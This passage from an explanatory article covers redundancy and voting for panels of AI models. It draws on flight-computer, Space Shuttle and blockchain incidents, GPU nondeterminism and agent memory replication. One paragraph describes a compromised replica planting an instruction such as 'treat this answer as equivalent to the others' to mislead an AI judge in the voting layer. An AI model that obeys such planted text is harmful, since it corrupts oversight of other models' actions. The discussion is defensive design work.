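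Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions for every GPU and uses only instructions whose rounding is defined by an international standard. With it, all seven multiplications matched exactly on the three GPU types. ReproFuse covers the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Other steps, such as attention (which relates each token to earlier ones), could in principle still give different results.

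| Remedy | Measured cost | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Gond and colleagues measured 24–36% lower throughput when all requests used them, and Zhao and colleagues up to 74% | Results on other types of GPU |
| LLM-42 | The server recalculated up to 11% of tokens when every request needed a reproducible answer | Results on other types of GPU |
| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels, but less on a quiet server | Results with other GPUs, kernel versions, number formats or numbers of GPUs |
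| LayerCast | The GPU reads twice as much weight data from memory as with 16-bit arithmetic | Occasional tokens with nearly tied scores |
| ReproFuse | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Steps outside the linear layers |

Even when their arithmetic is fixed, replicas can give different answers if the surrounding software gives them different inputs. *Vosti*, a 2026 paper on specifying deterministic inference, makes this point about the scheduler and the cache, which decide what text and stored results reach the kernels. Cooper and colleagues found a simple example in the standard prompt template for one Llama model, which inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different answers on different GPUs, but would have shown no difference with a fixed date.

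Operators should therefore keep everything the same across replicas. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs were all fixed, even on different physical cards. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the results, and some models compressed to whole-number weights were unpredictable even under fixed conditions. *BlockLock* (2026), one of the newest remedies, also limits its guarantee to a single deployment and counts each type of GPU as a separate deployment.

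Identical copies mainly help a voting layer check the machinery. If four copies should return the same bits and one doesn't, the cause is probably a hardware fault, corrupted data or a difference in configuration. But identical copies can't expose a common-mode failure. None of the remedies in the table can make different models give matching answers, so a voter for different models needs another way to compare them.

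### Exact matching and short labels

The simplest comparison treats two answers as equal only if every character is the same. Under that rule, "Reject" and "reject." don't match, and neither do two correct explanations worded differently. The usual solution is to have each replica choose from a short list of labels, as deVadoss and Artzt suggest. Exact matching then works, and a mismatch means that the replicas actually disagree.

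Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured how often that happens with small image classifiers. They paired neural networks that read handwritten digits, gave each pair 10,000 images, and accepted a digit only if both networks chose it. Otherwise the result was "undecided". The networks were tiny by today's standards, so the rates don't carry over to language models, but the experiment shows what a vote gains and loses.

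In one pair, the better network misread 42 images on its own and the weaker one misread 160. They agreed on a wrong digit only 19 times, but they were undecided on 158 images. In those 158 cases, the vote removed 23 of the better network's 42 errors but also discarded 135 of its correct answers. Across all pairs, the undecided rate ranged from 0.30% to 1.58%.

Doran and Reif also tried accepting a single network's answer only if its top choice was well ahead of the next. This reduced errors slightly but produced more uncertain results. A designer who changes the threshold still has to trade errors against uncertain results.

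Wrong answers are more likely to match when there are few possible labels. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, warned that agreement is not the same as correctness when few outputs are possible. With only "approve" and "reject", any two replicas that are both wrong must agree. With ten digits there are nine wrong answers, so two wrong networks would match only one time in nine if their errors were spread evenly. But Doran and Reif's two most similar networks both misread 126 images, and they chose the same wrong digit on 112 of them.

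### Numbers that nearly match

Many answers are numbers, and two sound replicas may calculate slightly different ones. The voter then needs a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept as a match. Stan's *Comparing floating-point numbers*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, gives two standard forms:

- An absolute tolerance accepts x and y if |x − y| ≤ ε.
- A relative tolerance accepts them if 2|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ ε.

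The absolute form needs a known scale. A tolerance of 0.5 is reasonable for a disk's percentage of used space but useless for its size in bytes. The relative form adapts to the scale but exaggerates small differences near zero. If one replica returns 0 and another returns 0.000001, the formula gives 2, its largest possible value.

Both forms of tolerance have a less obvious flaw, which is that A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. This can't happen with exact matching, which is transitive. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and three replicas return 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8. The first two differ by 0.4, as do the last two, so both pairs match. But 10.0 and 10.8 differ by 0.8, so they don't match.

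The size of the agreeing group then depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison loop. If the code compares every answer with the first to arrive, it finds three matching answers when 10.4 arrives first and only two when 10.0 does, so the same votes could meet a quorum of three on one run and miss it on the next. If the code instead adds an answer to a group whenever it matches any existing member, a long enough chain of answers, each close to the next, can put 10 and 20 in the same group.

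A safer rule is to accept a group only if its largest and smallest members differ by no more than the tolerance. In the example, no group of three qualifies, whatever the order, but two pairs do, so a voter with a quorum of two also needs a fixed rule for choosing between them.

Using the median avoids this choice. As long as most replicas are sound, the median lies within the range of the sound replicas' values. But there is a median even when the values are far apart. The median of 10, 500 and 9,000 is 500, which would not be a sound basis for action. A voter that uses the median should therefore also check that enough of the other values are close to it.

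Choosing the tolerance involves the same kind of compromise as choosing the Space Shuttle's limit for discarding sensor readings. A wide tolerance can make wrong answers match. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* calls wrong answers that fall within the tolerance of each other "similar errors", and a voter cannot distinguish them from correct answers that agree.

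### Two correct programs on either side of a threshold

A tolerance in the voter can't help if a small difference has already led to different decisions inside the replicas. Suppose two correct programs estimate how many gigabytes of old snapshots a disk holds, and each deletes them if its estimate is at least 100. One program computes 99.9999 and the other 100.0001. The estimates differ by only 0.0002, but the voter receives only the decisions, which are "keep" from one program and "delete" from the other.

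Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, described this difficulty in systems where separate teams write several versions of the same program. They showed that if the versions compute slightly different values and do not communicate, no method can guarantee that they all get the same result when they compare those values with a constant. The versions may therefore fail to reach a quorum even though none of them contains a fault.

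With three programs and one yes-or-no comparison, at least two must agree. A second comparison can split those two. Suppose the two programs that chose to act on the snapshots must next decide whether to archive or delete them, depending on whether the snapshots' average age is over 90 days. If the programs calculate 89.9999 and 90.0001, one archives and the other deletes. Three correct programs have now given three different answers, all probably acceptable, so the voter has no majority.

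Rounding the values before comparing them only moves the problem to different values. If both programs round to the nearest whole number, 99.9999 and 100.0001 both become 100, but 99.4999 and 99.5001 become 99 and 100. Treating all values within 0.001 of the threshold as equal to it also fails, because two nearly identical values can lie on either side of 100.001.

The proof in the textbook chapter covers every method of this kind. It concerns whole numbers of n bits, which is how a computer stores any value. Suppose a method converts each number to a shorter form of m bits and must give the same result for any two numbers that differ by less than 2^k, where m + k ≤ n. The only such method gives every number the same result, which makes it useless.

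If k is at least 1, the numbers 0 and 1 are close enough that they must get the same result. So must 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on up to the largest number. This chain links every number to every other, just as 10.4 linked 10.0 to 10.8, so all of them must get the same result.

The programs could avoid the problem by exchanging their values and agreeing on one before each comparison, or by using exact arithmetic. The chapter describes both as impractical for independently written programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson instead proposed confidence signals. If a program's value is too close to a threshold, the program still gives an answer but sends a no-confidence signal with it, and the voter ignores that answer.

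This works where rounding fails because a program can abstain. Suppose correct values always differ by less than 0.001, and each program sends the signal if its value is within 0.001 of the threshold. A correct program that sends no signal must be at least 0.001 away, so all other correct values lie on the same side as its own. Correct programs that send no signal therefore never disagree about that comparison. However, abstentions leave fewer votes, which gives the system less protection against a real fault, and if all the values are close to 100, every program may abstain.

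How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. Programs that use only current readings will agree again once the readings move away from the threshold. A disagreement about an aircraft's flight mode will also end if the mode depends on height and the programs keep checking the height. But if one program permanently marks a sensor as failed while another keeps using it, they may never agree again. For such systems the chapter's only practical advice is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe mode.

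Greedy decoding has the same problem at every token. Choosing between "know" at 46.64% and "have" at 46.65% means comparing two numbers of limited precision, and the chosen token then stays in the text. LayerCast only brings the numbers closer together, so it can make disagreements rare but can't rule them out. Batch-invariant kernels avoid the problem by making the numbers identical. MarginGate, which Zhao and colleagues describe, resembles a confidence signal in that it recalculates a token only when the scores are close enough for rounding to change the choice.

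In a panel of AI models, designers can often avoid the problem by having a central voter apply the threshold instead of each replica. Suppose each replica rates a command's risk from 0 to 100 and approves anything below 50. Ratings of 49, 50 and 51 produce one approval and two rejections, although the replicas almost agree. If the replicas send their ratings to the voter instead, the voter can take the median and apply the threshold once. This helps only where the threshold is the last step, because the voter can't take over a comparison that a replica makes within its chain of thought.

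### Matching by meaning

Replicas that propose their own plans or describe what they see can't always answer with a label or a number. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, presented at a 2024 conference on embedded real-time systems, addresses this problem. Conventional redundant computers treat any difference between their output bits as a fault. That doesn't suit tasks such as detecting objects in a camera image, where several slightly different outputs can all be correct. The paper proposes checking whether the outputs mean the same thing, for instance whether each replica detects the object with enough confidence.

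It also proposes giving each replica a slightly different input, such as the same image with a little random noise. The difference should not affect the right answer, but it changes the calculation, so copies of one model may no longer make the same mistake. This deliberately gives up bit-for-bit agreement for some protection against the model's own errors. However, a confidence threshold makes consistent comparison difficult again, because two replicas can detect the same pedestrian with confidence of 0.499 and 0.501 and fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold.

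For text and code, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests comparing only the properties that later steps will use. It treats two results y and y′ as equivalent if π(y) = π(y′), where π(y) stands for the relevant properties of y. For a program written by an AI model, these properties might include how it behaves in tests, which files it changes and what other software it requires. The designer fixes the list of properties before the models run.

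In the backup example, π could be the list of files a command would delete. Two replicas might write different commands, but the voter can run both in a test mode that deletes nothing and compare the lists. Exact matching is transitive, so the order of the answers doesn't affect the result. The method depends on which properties the designers choose. If they choose only the list of deleted files, two commands that delete the same files would count as equivalent even if one also made the remaining backups readable to everyone. Mandl and colleagues offer a design method but do not measure how often designers choose well.

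Some answers can't be reduced to such a list. A common method for these is to convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and to group answers whose numbers are similar. Grouping by similarity is a form of tolerance, so it has the same problem with chains. It can also miss a short but decisive word such as "not", because "delete the backups" and "do not delete the backups" may get similar numbers.

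Another method uses a model to test whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used this in 2023 to estimate how uncertain a language model is. Two answers match if each entails the other. In the Feynman example, "born in Queens" entails "born in New York City", but not the reverse, so the voter would separate two correct answers. If entailment in one direction were enough, "New York City" would match both "Queens" and "Brooklyn", which contradict each other.

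### The judge is one more component

If a model decides whether two answers mean the same thing, it is part of the voter, and its mistakes can change the count. The system may miss a quorum if the model treats equivalent answers as different. The model may also treat different answers as equivalent, such as "delete all backups except the newest" and "delete all backups, including the newest", which have similar wording. The system may then act on a decision that too few replicas supported.

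Small error rates add up because the judge has to make many comparisons. Four answers form six pairs, and seven form 21. If a judge is wrong about 2% of pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, with four answers and about 35% with seven. Not every error changes the outcome. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group takes fewer comparisons, but this is safe only if the judge's decisions are transitive, which is not guaranteed.

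The judge can also fail in the ways described earlier in this section. On a busy server, it may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. It also reads text that the replicas wrote, so a faulty or compromised replica could include an instruction such as "treat this answer as equivalent to the others". A voter that compares fixed labels isn't vulnerable to such instructions, because it doesn't interpret the text.

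A designer can replicate the judge. Each verdict is either "same" or "different", so ordinary code can count the verdicts without a further judge. But three judges comparing six pairs of answers make 18 model calls for one decision, and copies of one judge will tend to misread the same sentences.

It is usually easier to limit what the judge can do. Ordinary code can first require the replicas' proposed actions to match exactly, such as the list of files to delete. The judge then reads the replicas' explanations and may block the action if they contradict each other, but it can't approve an action that failed the exact match. If the judge blocks a sound command by mistake, the command is delayed, which is acceptable where waiting is harmless. If it misses a contradiction, the vote is no weaker than it would have been without a judge.

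## How do replicas fall out of step in time, memory and version?

Every comparison method described so far relies on the replicas having the same inputs, times, memories and software versions. If they don't, four sound replicas can split two against two.

The best-documented cases of desynchronisation come from aircraft, the Space Shuttle and two blockchains, none of which contain AI. A panel of AI models can have all the same problems. Its models can also fall out of step because their memory depends on more than the events they have processed.

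### Readings taken at different moments

*Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes two ways to run redundant flight computers. In a synchronous design, the computers signal one another at fixed points in the program so that they all process the same data at the same time. If a computer's signal doesn't arrive in time, the others mark it as failed. In an asynchronous design, each computer runs at its own pace. The timing difference between them, called skew, varies unpredictably, so the voter needs a wider tolerance when it compares their results.

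The AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter that NASA and the US military tested in the 1980s, had three asynchronous computers. In *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, Mackall (1988) reports that the contractor believed synchronising them would create a single point of failure, so that lightning or electromagnetic interference might disable all three at once.

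Each computer ran its main calculations 64 times a second, so two of them could read the pilot's stick almost 1/64 of a second apart. The designers assumed that a pilot might go from no command to full command in a tenth of a second. At that speed, the two readings could differ by about 16% of the command's range, which could look like a broken sensor. Reading the sensors four times as often cut the difference to less than 4%.

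Some of the control software multiplied its inputs by large factors, so even small differences between the computers could push their outputs further apart than the tolerance allowed. Each computer also set its own software switches, which selected different calculations, for instance when the pilot moved the rudder pedals. If one computer switched before the others, its outputs no longer matched theirs, and the voter treated this as a hardware failure. Independently written programs have the same problem when their values fall on opposite sides of a threshold, but these three programs were identical and differed only in timing.

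### Flight 44

On flight 44 of the AFTI/F-16, each of the three computers marked the other two as failed, although there was no hardware fault. This story is often repeated, and Mackall's report confirms it.

The pilot was flying at 170 knots with the rudder pedals fully pressed. In some flight modes, the software removed pedal commands below that speed. Sensor noise and skew made the computers' airspeed values differ by about 3 knots, so each let through a different amount of the pedal command. That amount became the starting value of an integrator, which keeps a running total, and the computers' outputs moved steadily apart.

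The system should then have switched to a simpler analogue backup. It didn't, because the designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible and the software made no provision for them. The pilot could not reset the system, but landed safely with one computer in control. *Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984) apparently describes the same flight, and adds that the pilot could no longer tell what the flight control system was doing. One computer was sending data to the rest of the aircraft while another was receiving.

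Earlier flights had produced three false failures, each affecting a single computer's signals. Engineers worried that skew could disable several computers at once, but the programme accepted the risk.

Mackall counts 15 false failures in about 175 flight hours, all due to design flaws, and one real failure, caused by a faulty connector pin. Regenie and colleagues count nine failures in 177.2 hours and attribute seven to skew. The two reports evidently use different definitions, but in both, false alarms greatly outnumber hardware faults.

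To fix a similar problem with a switch in the roll controls, engineers made the computers vote on the switch's position. The new software passed extensive simulation tests, but the failure returned on the first flight meant to reproduce it. The software counted the votes correctly, but each computer still used its own unvoted value.

### The cost of keeping in step

Mackall concludes that the asynchronous design made the AFTI/F-16 untestable, because nobody could try every possible time difference between its three computers. The design's benefits were only assumed. Regenie and colleagues compared it with three other NASA systems and reached a less one-sided conclusion.

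| System | Timing | Task | Problems in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-8 test aircraft | Synchronous | Fairly simple flight control | Faults in single computers, none from software |
| REBUS, an experimental backup for the F-8 | Asynchronous, with no data exchanged between computers | Return to base and land | None |
| HiMAT, a remotely piloted aircraft | Asynchronous | Complex control shared with computers on the ground | Three, one of which led to a landing with the wheels up |
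| AFTI/F-16 | Asynchronous, with data exchanged between computers | Eight complex flight modes | Nine, seven of them from skew |

REBUS avoided skew problems because each of its computers used its own sensors, and the comparison took place in the actuators that move the control surfaces. Regenie and colleagues conclude that complexity is a major factor in reliability and that neither timing design alone determines reliability. Their comparison covers only four systems, which do very different jobs, so it can't separate the effect of timing from that of complexity.

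In early tests of the F-8, one computer occasionally fell out of step with the other two, and sometimes all three failed to synchronise when the power came on. The programmers had put the synchronisation point at a place in the program where the timing varied.

A computer that fails gradually can also disrupt the healthy ones. NASA's *Shuttle ALT Free Flight 1* describes a 1977 landing test in which one of the Shuttle's four synchronised computers had a cracked solder joint that kept opening and closing. The computer still reached its synchronisation points but failed to send commands to some sensors, so the other three also had to work with missing data. They took about 0.4 seconds, or ten control cycles, to vote out the faulty computer, and then recovered.

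In a panel of AI models, the gaps between readings can be much longer. If each replica checks the disk itself, a slow model may see data minutes newer or older than what the others see. The voting layer can prevent this by taking one snapshot of the disk and sending it to every replica. This follows Mackall's recommendation that redundant systems compare results only if they come from matching inputs.

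However, a single snapshot is also a single point of failure. On flight 15 of the AFTI/F-16, the only unit that relayed the pilot's mode selections failed and sent 50 mode-change requests a second. All three flight computers acted on them, changing mode about five times a second. Simulations later showed that the whole digital system would have failed if the pilot had been manoeuvring. A panel could instead have several replicas take readings, exchange them and agree on one set before reasoning, though this requires another round of messages.

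### The Space Shuttle's first launch attempt

Replicas that read separate clocks can also disagree. Garman (1981), a software manager at NASA, imagines in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* several computers that must fire an explosive charge on the first cycle after 3:00. If one reads its clock at 3:00.001 and another at 2:59.999, they fire on different cycles. Garman explains how the Shuttle's designers solved this problem, and how a bug in their solution stopped the first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981.

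The Shuttle's four main computers ran identical software. They took the time from the operating system's timer queue, a list of the times at which processes were due to start, instead of reading a clock. Hundreds of processes started every second, so the next time on the list was always just ahead of the true time. It was also identical, to the last bit, in all four computers. The only exception was the first computer that technicians switched on, which could read the real clock because its queue was supposed to be empty.

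This first computer then calculated when regular processing should begin, choosing a moment slightly in the future that would match the rhythm of the Shuttle's telemetry (the measurements it sends to the ground). Two changes to the software upset this calculation:

1. About two years before the launch, programmers added a shared routine that ran just before the calculation and set up the data connections. The routine contained a delay, which put an entry in the timer queue. Since the queue was no longer empty, the computer used that entry as the current time. The entry was close enough to the true time to do no harm.
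2. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to prevent an overload in another part of the software. The entry was now far enough ahead that, with a probability of 1 in 67, the calculated start time appeared to be in the past.

For example, suppose the true time is 0, the delay ends at 35 milliseconds and the calculated start time is 30 milliseconds. The computer uses 35 as the current time, so it treats the start time as already past, although it is still 30 milliseconds away. When a start time was in the past, the operating system moved it one cycle later, so almost all processing in the four computers ran one cycle late.

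This happened when technicians switched on the first computer, 30 hours before the planned launch. The four computers were all late by the same amount, so comparing them could not reveal the error. A few processes didn't depend on the calculated start time and ran on schedule. One of them, which collected commands from Mission Control, was now a cycle ahead of everything else.

A fifth computer ran backup software from a different company, in case a bug disabled all four main computers. It kept up to date by monitoring the data that the main computers requested from sensors and other equipment. To guard against a failing main system, it stopped using any connection on which a request came at an unexpected time. When the crew tried to start the backup about 20 minutes before launch, it detected the early requests and ignored two of the four main groups of connections. It could not synchronise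 with the main computers, and NASA postponed the launch. Restarting the main computers that night cleared the fault, and the Shuttle flew two days later. Engineers found the full cause about eight hours after lift-off.

Testers had little chance of finding the bug. Nobody expected a delay in a connection routine to affect the calculation of a start time, and the delay was lengthened late in the test programme. Most simulations began from a saved state to avoid a full start. Even a full start would have revealed the error only if the laboratory had an accurate model of the telemetry or ran the main and backup software together. With odds of 1 in 67, testers would have needed about 200 such starts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Garman believes it did appear in one laboratory about four months before the flight. It would probably not have recurred when testers tried again,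 so they could easily have blamed the equipment.

In a later summary, *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, Garman calls the problem "otherwise benign". The main computers could have flown the Shuttle while running one cycle late, and the error stopped the launch only because the backup couldn't follow them. To add the backup, programmers had also had to change the main software so that it made requests at predictable times, but they had not converted every process.

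Garman's 1981 paper reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had raised net reliability. The backup protected the Shuttle against a bug shared by all four main computers but made the whole system more complicated. The main software might have become just as reliable without a backup to rely on. Still, almost everyone who worked on the main software felt more comfortable having the backup. Garman gives no figures, so this is an insider's doubt rather than a measurement, but it applies to any voting layer that adds a different kind of replica as insurance.

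An AI voting layer can send every replica the same timestamp with the question, so that a rule about snapshots "older than 90 days" has the same cutoff date for all of them. As the Shuttle showed, replicas can agree on the time and all be wrong, so something outside the group should also check the time.

### Different versions and settings

Replicas whose data and clocks agree can still apply different rules. This has happened on two blockchains, which are networks of computers that vote on which transactions are valid.

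Five teams independently write the programs that check Ethereum transactions, so that a bug in one won't mislead the whole network. On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a public test network. The software needed the address of the deposit contract, which is different on every Ethereum network. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five teams had not set the correct address for Holesky. One of them, the team that writes Geth, told the Ethereum Foundation that it had set no deposit address at all.

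Shortly after the upgrade, an invalid block (a batch of transactions) appeared on Holesky. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that the three misconfigured programs accepted it. The other two worked correctly, as EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) records, but most of the network used the misconfigured three, so a supermajority voted for the invalid block. Having five programs available helped little because most operators chose the same few. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that even the developers of Lodestar, another Ethereum program, had paired all their Holesky validators (the computers that vote) with Geth.

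Developers found the wrong setting within an hour and quickly released a fix, but by then the validators had voted. Ethereum software follows the chain with the most votes. Once a checkpoint has enough votes, the software ignores any block that doesn't build on it. The invalid block was now part of such a checkpoint, so even computers with corrected software could not rejoin the valid chain.

Seri-Levi's team develops Lighthouse, one of the programs that manage the voting. The team added options to ignore a named block and everything built on it, and to connect manually to a computer known to be on the valid chain. Lighthouse could not discard old data while the network remained undecided. Its disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and some computers ran out of memory.

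A safeguard against conflicting votes also hindered recovery. Each validator keeps a record of its votes so that it never casts two that conflict, which the network would penalise. A validator that had voted for the invalid chain therefore risked a penalty if it then voted for the valid one. EthStaker, a community group for validator operators, initially warned them not to disable this protection, but by 28 February it was telling them to remove it and get their validators back online.

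The Ethereum Foundation (2025) says recovery took a lot of coordination among independent operators. According to *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (Beiko, 2025), the network had recovered by 18 March, but so many validators had left that processing their exits would take about a year. Developers had to launch another test network to test that part of the upgrade.

A similar split affected the live network of Cardano, another blockchain, at about 08:00 UTC on 21 November 2025, according to the *Incident report* (2025) from Intersect, the organisation that coordinates Cardano's development. A malformed transaction triggered a bug in the code that converts incoming bytes into usable data. CryptoSlate's *FBI called as Cardano split in two by a single transaction* explains that the bug had been in the software since 2022 but had no effect until versions 10.3 to 10.5.1 used that code in a new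 way. Newer versions accepted the transaction and older ones correctly rejected it, so the network split into two chains.

After the Cardano blockchain split, both chains continued to grow. The Block's *Hoskinson involves FBI after developer's 'careless' experiment splits Cardano blockchain* (2025) reports that developers released patches within three hours and that the chains had converged by the next day. In *November 2025 Incident*, the Cardano Foundation's own account, Zinetti (2025) partly credits clear instructions to operators for the recovery. The same anomaly had appeared on Cardano's test network a day before the split.

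For an AI replica, the version includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the code that parses its answers. An operator who upgrades four replicas one at a time runs a mix of versions until the last upgrade is complete. The voting layer could attach a version number to each vote and pause important decisions during an upgrade. Upgrading all the replicas at once avoids this mix but exposes every replica to any bug in the new version. On Cardano, the older computers that caused the split were also the ones that rejected the bad transaction.

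On Holesky, the computers with the correct settings were in the minority, so a supervisor that restarts outvoted replicas would have restarted them. Before restarting an outvoted replica, a supervisor should check whether its data or version differs from that of the others.

### Why the same log no longer gives the same state

Replicated databases stay in step through state machine replication, in which every replica starts in the same state and applies the same commands in the same order. If the state is s and the command is i, a fixed function f gives the next state, s′ = f(s, i). A replica that restarts can therefore copy the log of commands, replay it and reach the same state as the others.

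An AI agent breaks this rule because f is no longer fixed. Even a rounding difference can change the text an agent writes, and that text becomes part of its memory. Replicas may also retrieve different documents or summarise the same events differently. The rule could still hold for bit-exact copies of one model that receive identical inputs, but not for a panel of different models.

*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes defining correctness by a set of acceptable actions, each with its reasons, instead of a single correct next state. The set depends on the system's state, the request, the current observations, the policies in force and the agent's "epistemic state". The epistemic state is everything the agent has retained that affects its choices, including retrieved evidence, summaries, assumptions and earlier reasoning. If a disk is filling up, one agent may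 delete temporary files and another may clear a cache, and both can be correct. A traditional database is the special case in which the set always contains exactly one action.

The paper also lists eight types of failure, two of which concern memory. In "epistemic divergence", agents receive the same request but hold incompatible knowledge. For example, two agents investigate the same incident but retrieve different records of past software releases. One concludes that returning to the previous version is safe, while the other finds that this would break a database migration. Both see the same application data, so an ordinary consistency check does not detect the problem.

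In "context amnesia", an agent loses information it still needs, perhaps because software shortened its memory to save space. It might cancel a failed plan, discard the evidence of why it failed, and later propose the same plan again. The paper's stated contributions are definitions, an outline of an architecture and this list of failures, so it does not measure how often either failure occurs.

### Copying and repairing an agent's memory

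When a replica rejoins the panel, a copy of the event log may not give it all the information the other replicas have. In the backup example, the log might record that an operator cancelled an earlier cleanup, but not the reason the other replicas had worked out, which was that the directory called "active" held the only restore points. The returning replica could then approve a dangerous command that the others have reason to reject.

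He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, present a method for sharing such conclusions, called epistemic state replication. It divides a replica's knowledge into two parts:

- The evidence log contains measurements, transactions and other events. Conventional consensus software keeps it in the same order on every replica.
- The belief lineage contains the replica's conclusions. Each belief has a time and links to the evidence or earlier beliefs that support it. Replicas can word their beliefs differently as long as the practical meaning is compatible.

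A replica sends the others its important conclusions with these links, but leaves out most of the reasoning text. If the receiver lacks a belief that supports a new one, it requests that belief from the sender, then any beliefs behind it, until the chain is complete. It then checks for contradictions with the beliefs it already holds. It may accept, repair, reject or set aside the new belief, or refer it to a human operator.

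The links also help undo mistakes. Suppose a brief network fault leads an agent to conclude that Database 3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and records that all traffic must go to Database 1. If an operator restores Database 3 but leaves the agent's memory unchanged, the agent will shut it down again. He and Yu's method removes the false belief and everything derived from it. If a removed belief also had valid support, the system tries to derive it again from that support alone.

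This works only if the links are accurate, and He and Yu include them among the components the system must trust. If a model relies on a belief without recording the link, the rollback will miss whatever followed from that belief. Copying beliefs can also spread one replica's mistake to the rest, which makes their votes less independent. A returning replica could reduce this risk by copying only its peers' evidence and drawing its own conclusions, but that takes longer and may again produce different beliefs.

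He and Yu also prove a limit on how far two replicas' beliefs can drift apart. Let d be the distance between their meanings on some chosen scale. The proof assumes that each shared update multiplies the distance by at most γ, a number between 0 and 1, and that errors add at most δ on average:

E[d at the next step] ≤ γ · E[d now] + δ

Here E means the average over many possible runs. After many steps, the average distance is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, for example, the bound is 0.2.

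Replicas can still differ widely when their average distance is low. If they count as incompatible at any distance above 1, a limit of 0.2 on the average allows them to be incompatible up to 20% of the time. The assumption about γ is also demanding, because it requires every shared update to bring the replicas closer together. He and Yu say this isn't true of language models in general, and they expect it only under strict rules for checking beliefs and resolving contradictions.

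The researchers tested a prototype in a simulation in which five replicas, running three models from 2024, managed 100 cloud services. They injected network faults that made the replicas wrongly conclude that a database had crashed. When recovery restored only the services, the replicas made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per fault. When it also corrected their beliefs, the average fell to 0.15.

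The difference is large, but it comes from one recorded simulation run. He and Yu did not keep the exact prompts, the random seed or the data needed to calculate variation between runs. They describe the results as a sign that the method is feasible, not evidence of how well it would work in practice.

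## What happens when the replicas cannot agree?

Sound replicas may see different data, or judge the same data differently, and leave the voter without a decision. In the backup example, where four replicas vote and the quorum is three, this can happen in four ways:

- **Tie:** two replicas approve the command and two reject it.
- **Plurality below the quorum:** each replica proposes its own plan. Two want to archive the old snapshots, one wants to delete them and one wants to move them, so archiving leads with only two votes.
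- **Timeout:** two replicas approve, and the other two haven't answered by the deadline.
- **Endless revision:** the replicas read one another's answers and keep changing their own, so the vote never settles.

The designer has to choose in advance what the system does when the replicas cannot agree. It can stop, keep following its last command, switch to a simpler controller, retry the vote or ask a human. The best choice depends on why the vote failed and on what happens while the system waits.

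### A chatbot can stay silent, but a moving car can't

A chatbot can usually decline to answer without doing much harm, and *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) builds a method on this. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. In each round, the software picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then checks how likely each of the k models was to give that answer, and accepts it with this probability:

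(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities)

Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe. If they give an answer probabilities of 20%, 25% and 30%, the software accepts it 90% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.1%, 0.1% and 30%, perhaps because one model is unsafe, the software accepts the answer only about 1% of the time. After R rounds without an accepted answer, the chatbot abstains.

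A larger R means fewer refusals but more risk. The method's definition of safety counts a chatbot that never answers as perfectly safe and leaves out the harm to a user who urgently needed an answer. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a liveness requirement and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a particular task.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so it has to act even while its replicas disagree. The table compares the five responses for both systems.

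| Response | Chatbot | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The user gets no answer | The car may block the road, or another vehicle may hit it from behind |
| Keep the last command | Of little use, because each question needs its own answer | Reasonable for a fraction of a second, then increasingly dangerous |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A fixed message or a more cautious model | A separate program that slows down, stays in lane and pulls over |
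| Retry | Costs a few seconds | Possible only if the new vote finishes before the car must act |
| Ask a human | Works if staff are available | Too slow at speed, but useful once the car has stopped somewhere safe |

A stationary car can still cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars relied on two of the responses in the table, stopping and asking a human, although no replicas were voting. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed some replies and added to the congestion.

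*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could obstruct the streets in an earthquake or fire. Some of the cars were blocking each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that remote staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because they may have to free certain cars first.

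A designer who plans to ask a human when the replicas can't agree can't staff the team that answers for an average day, because whatever confuses one car or one panel of models will probably confuse many others at the same moment.

### Ties and votes below the quorum

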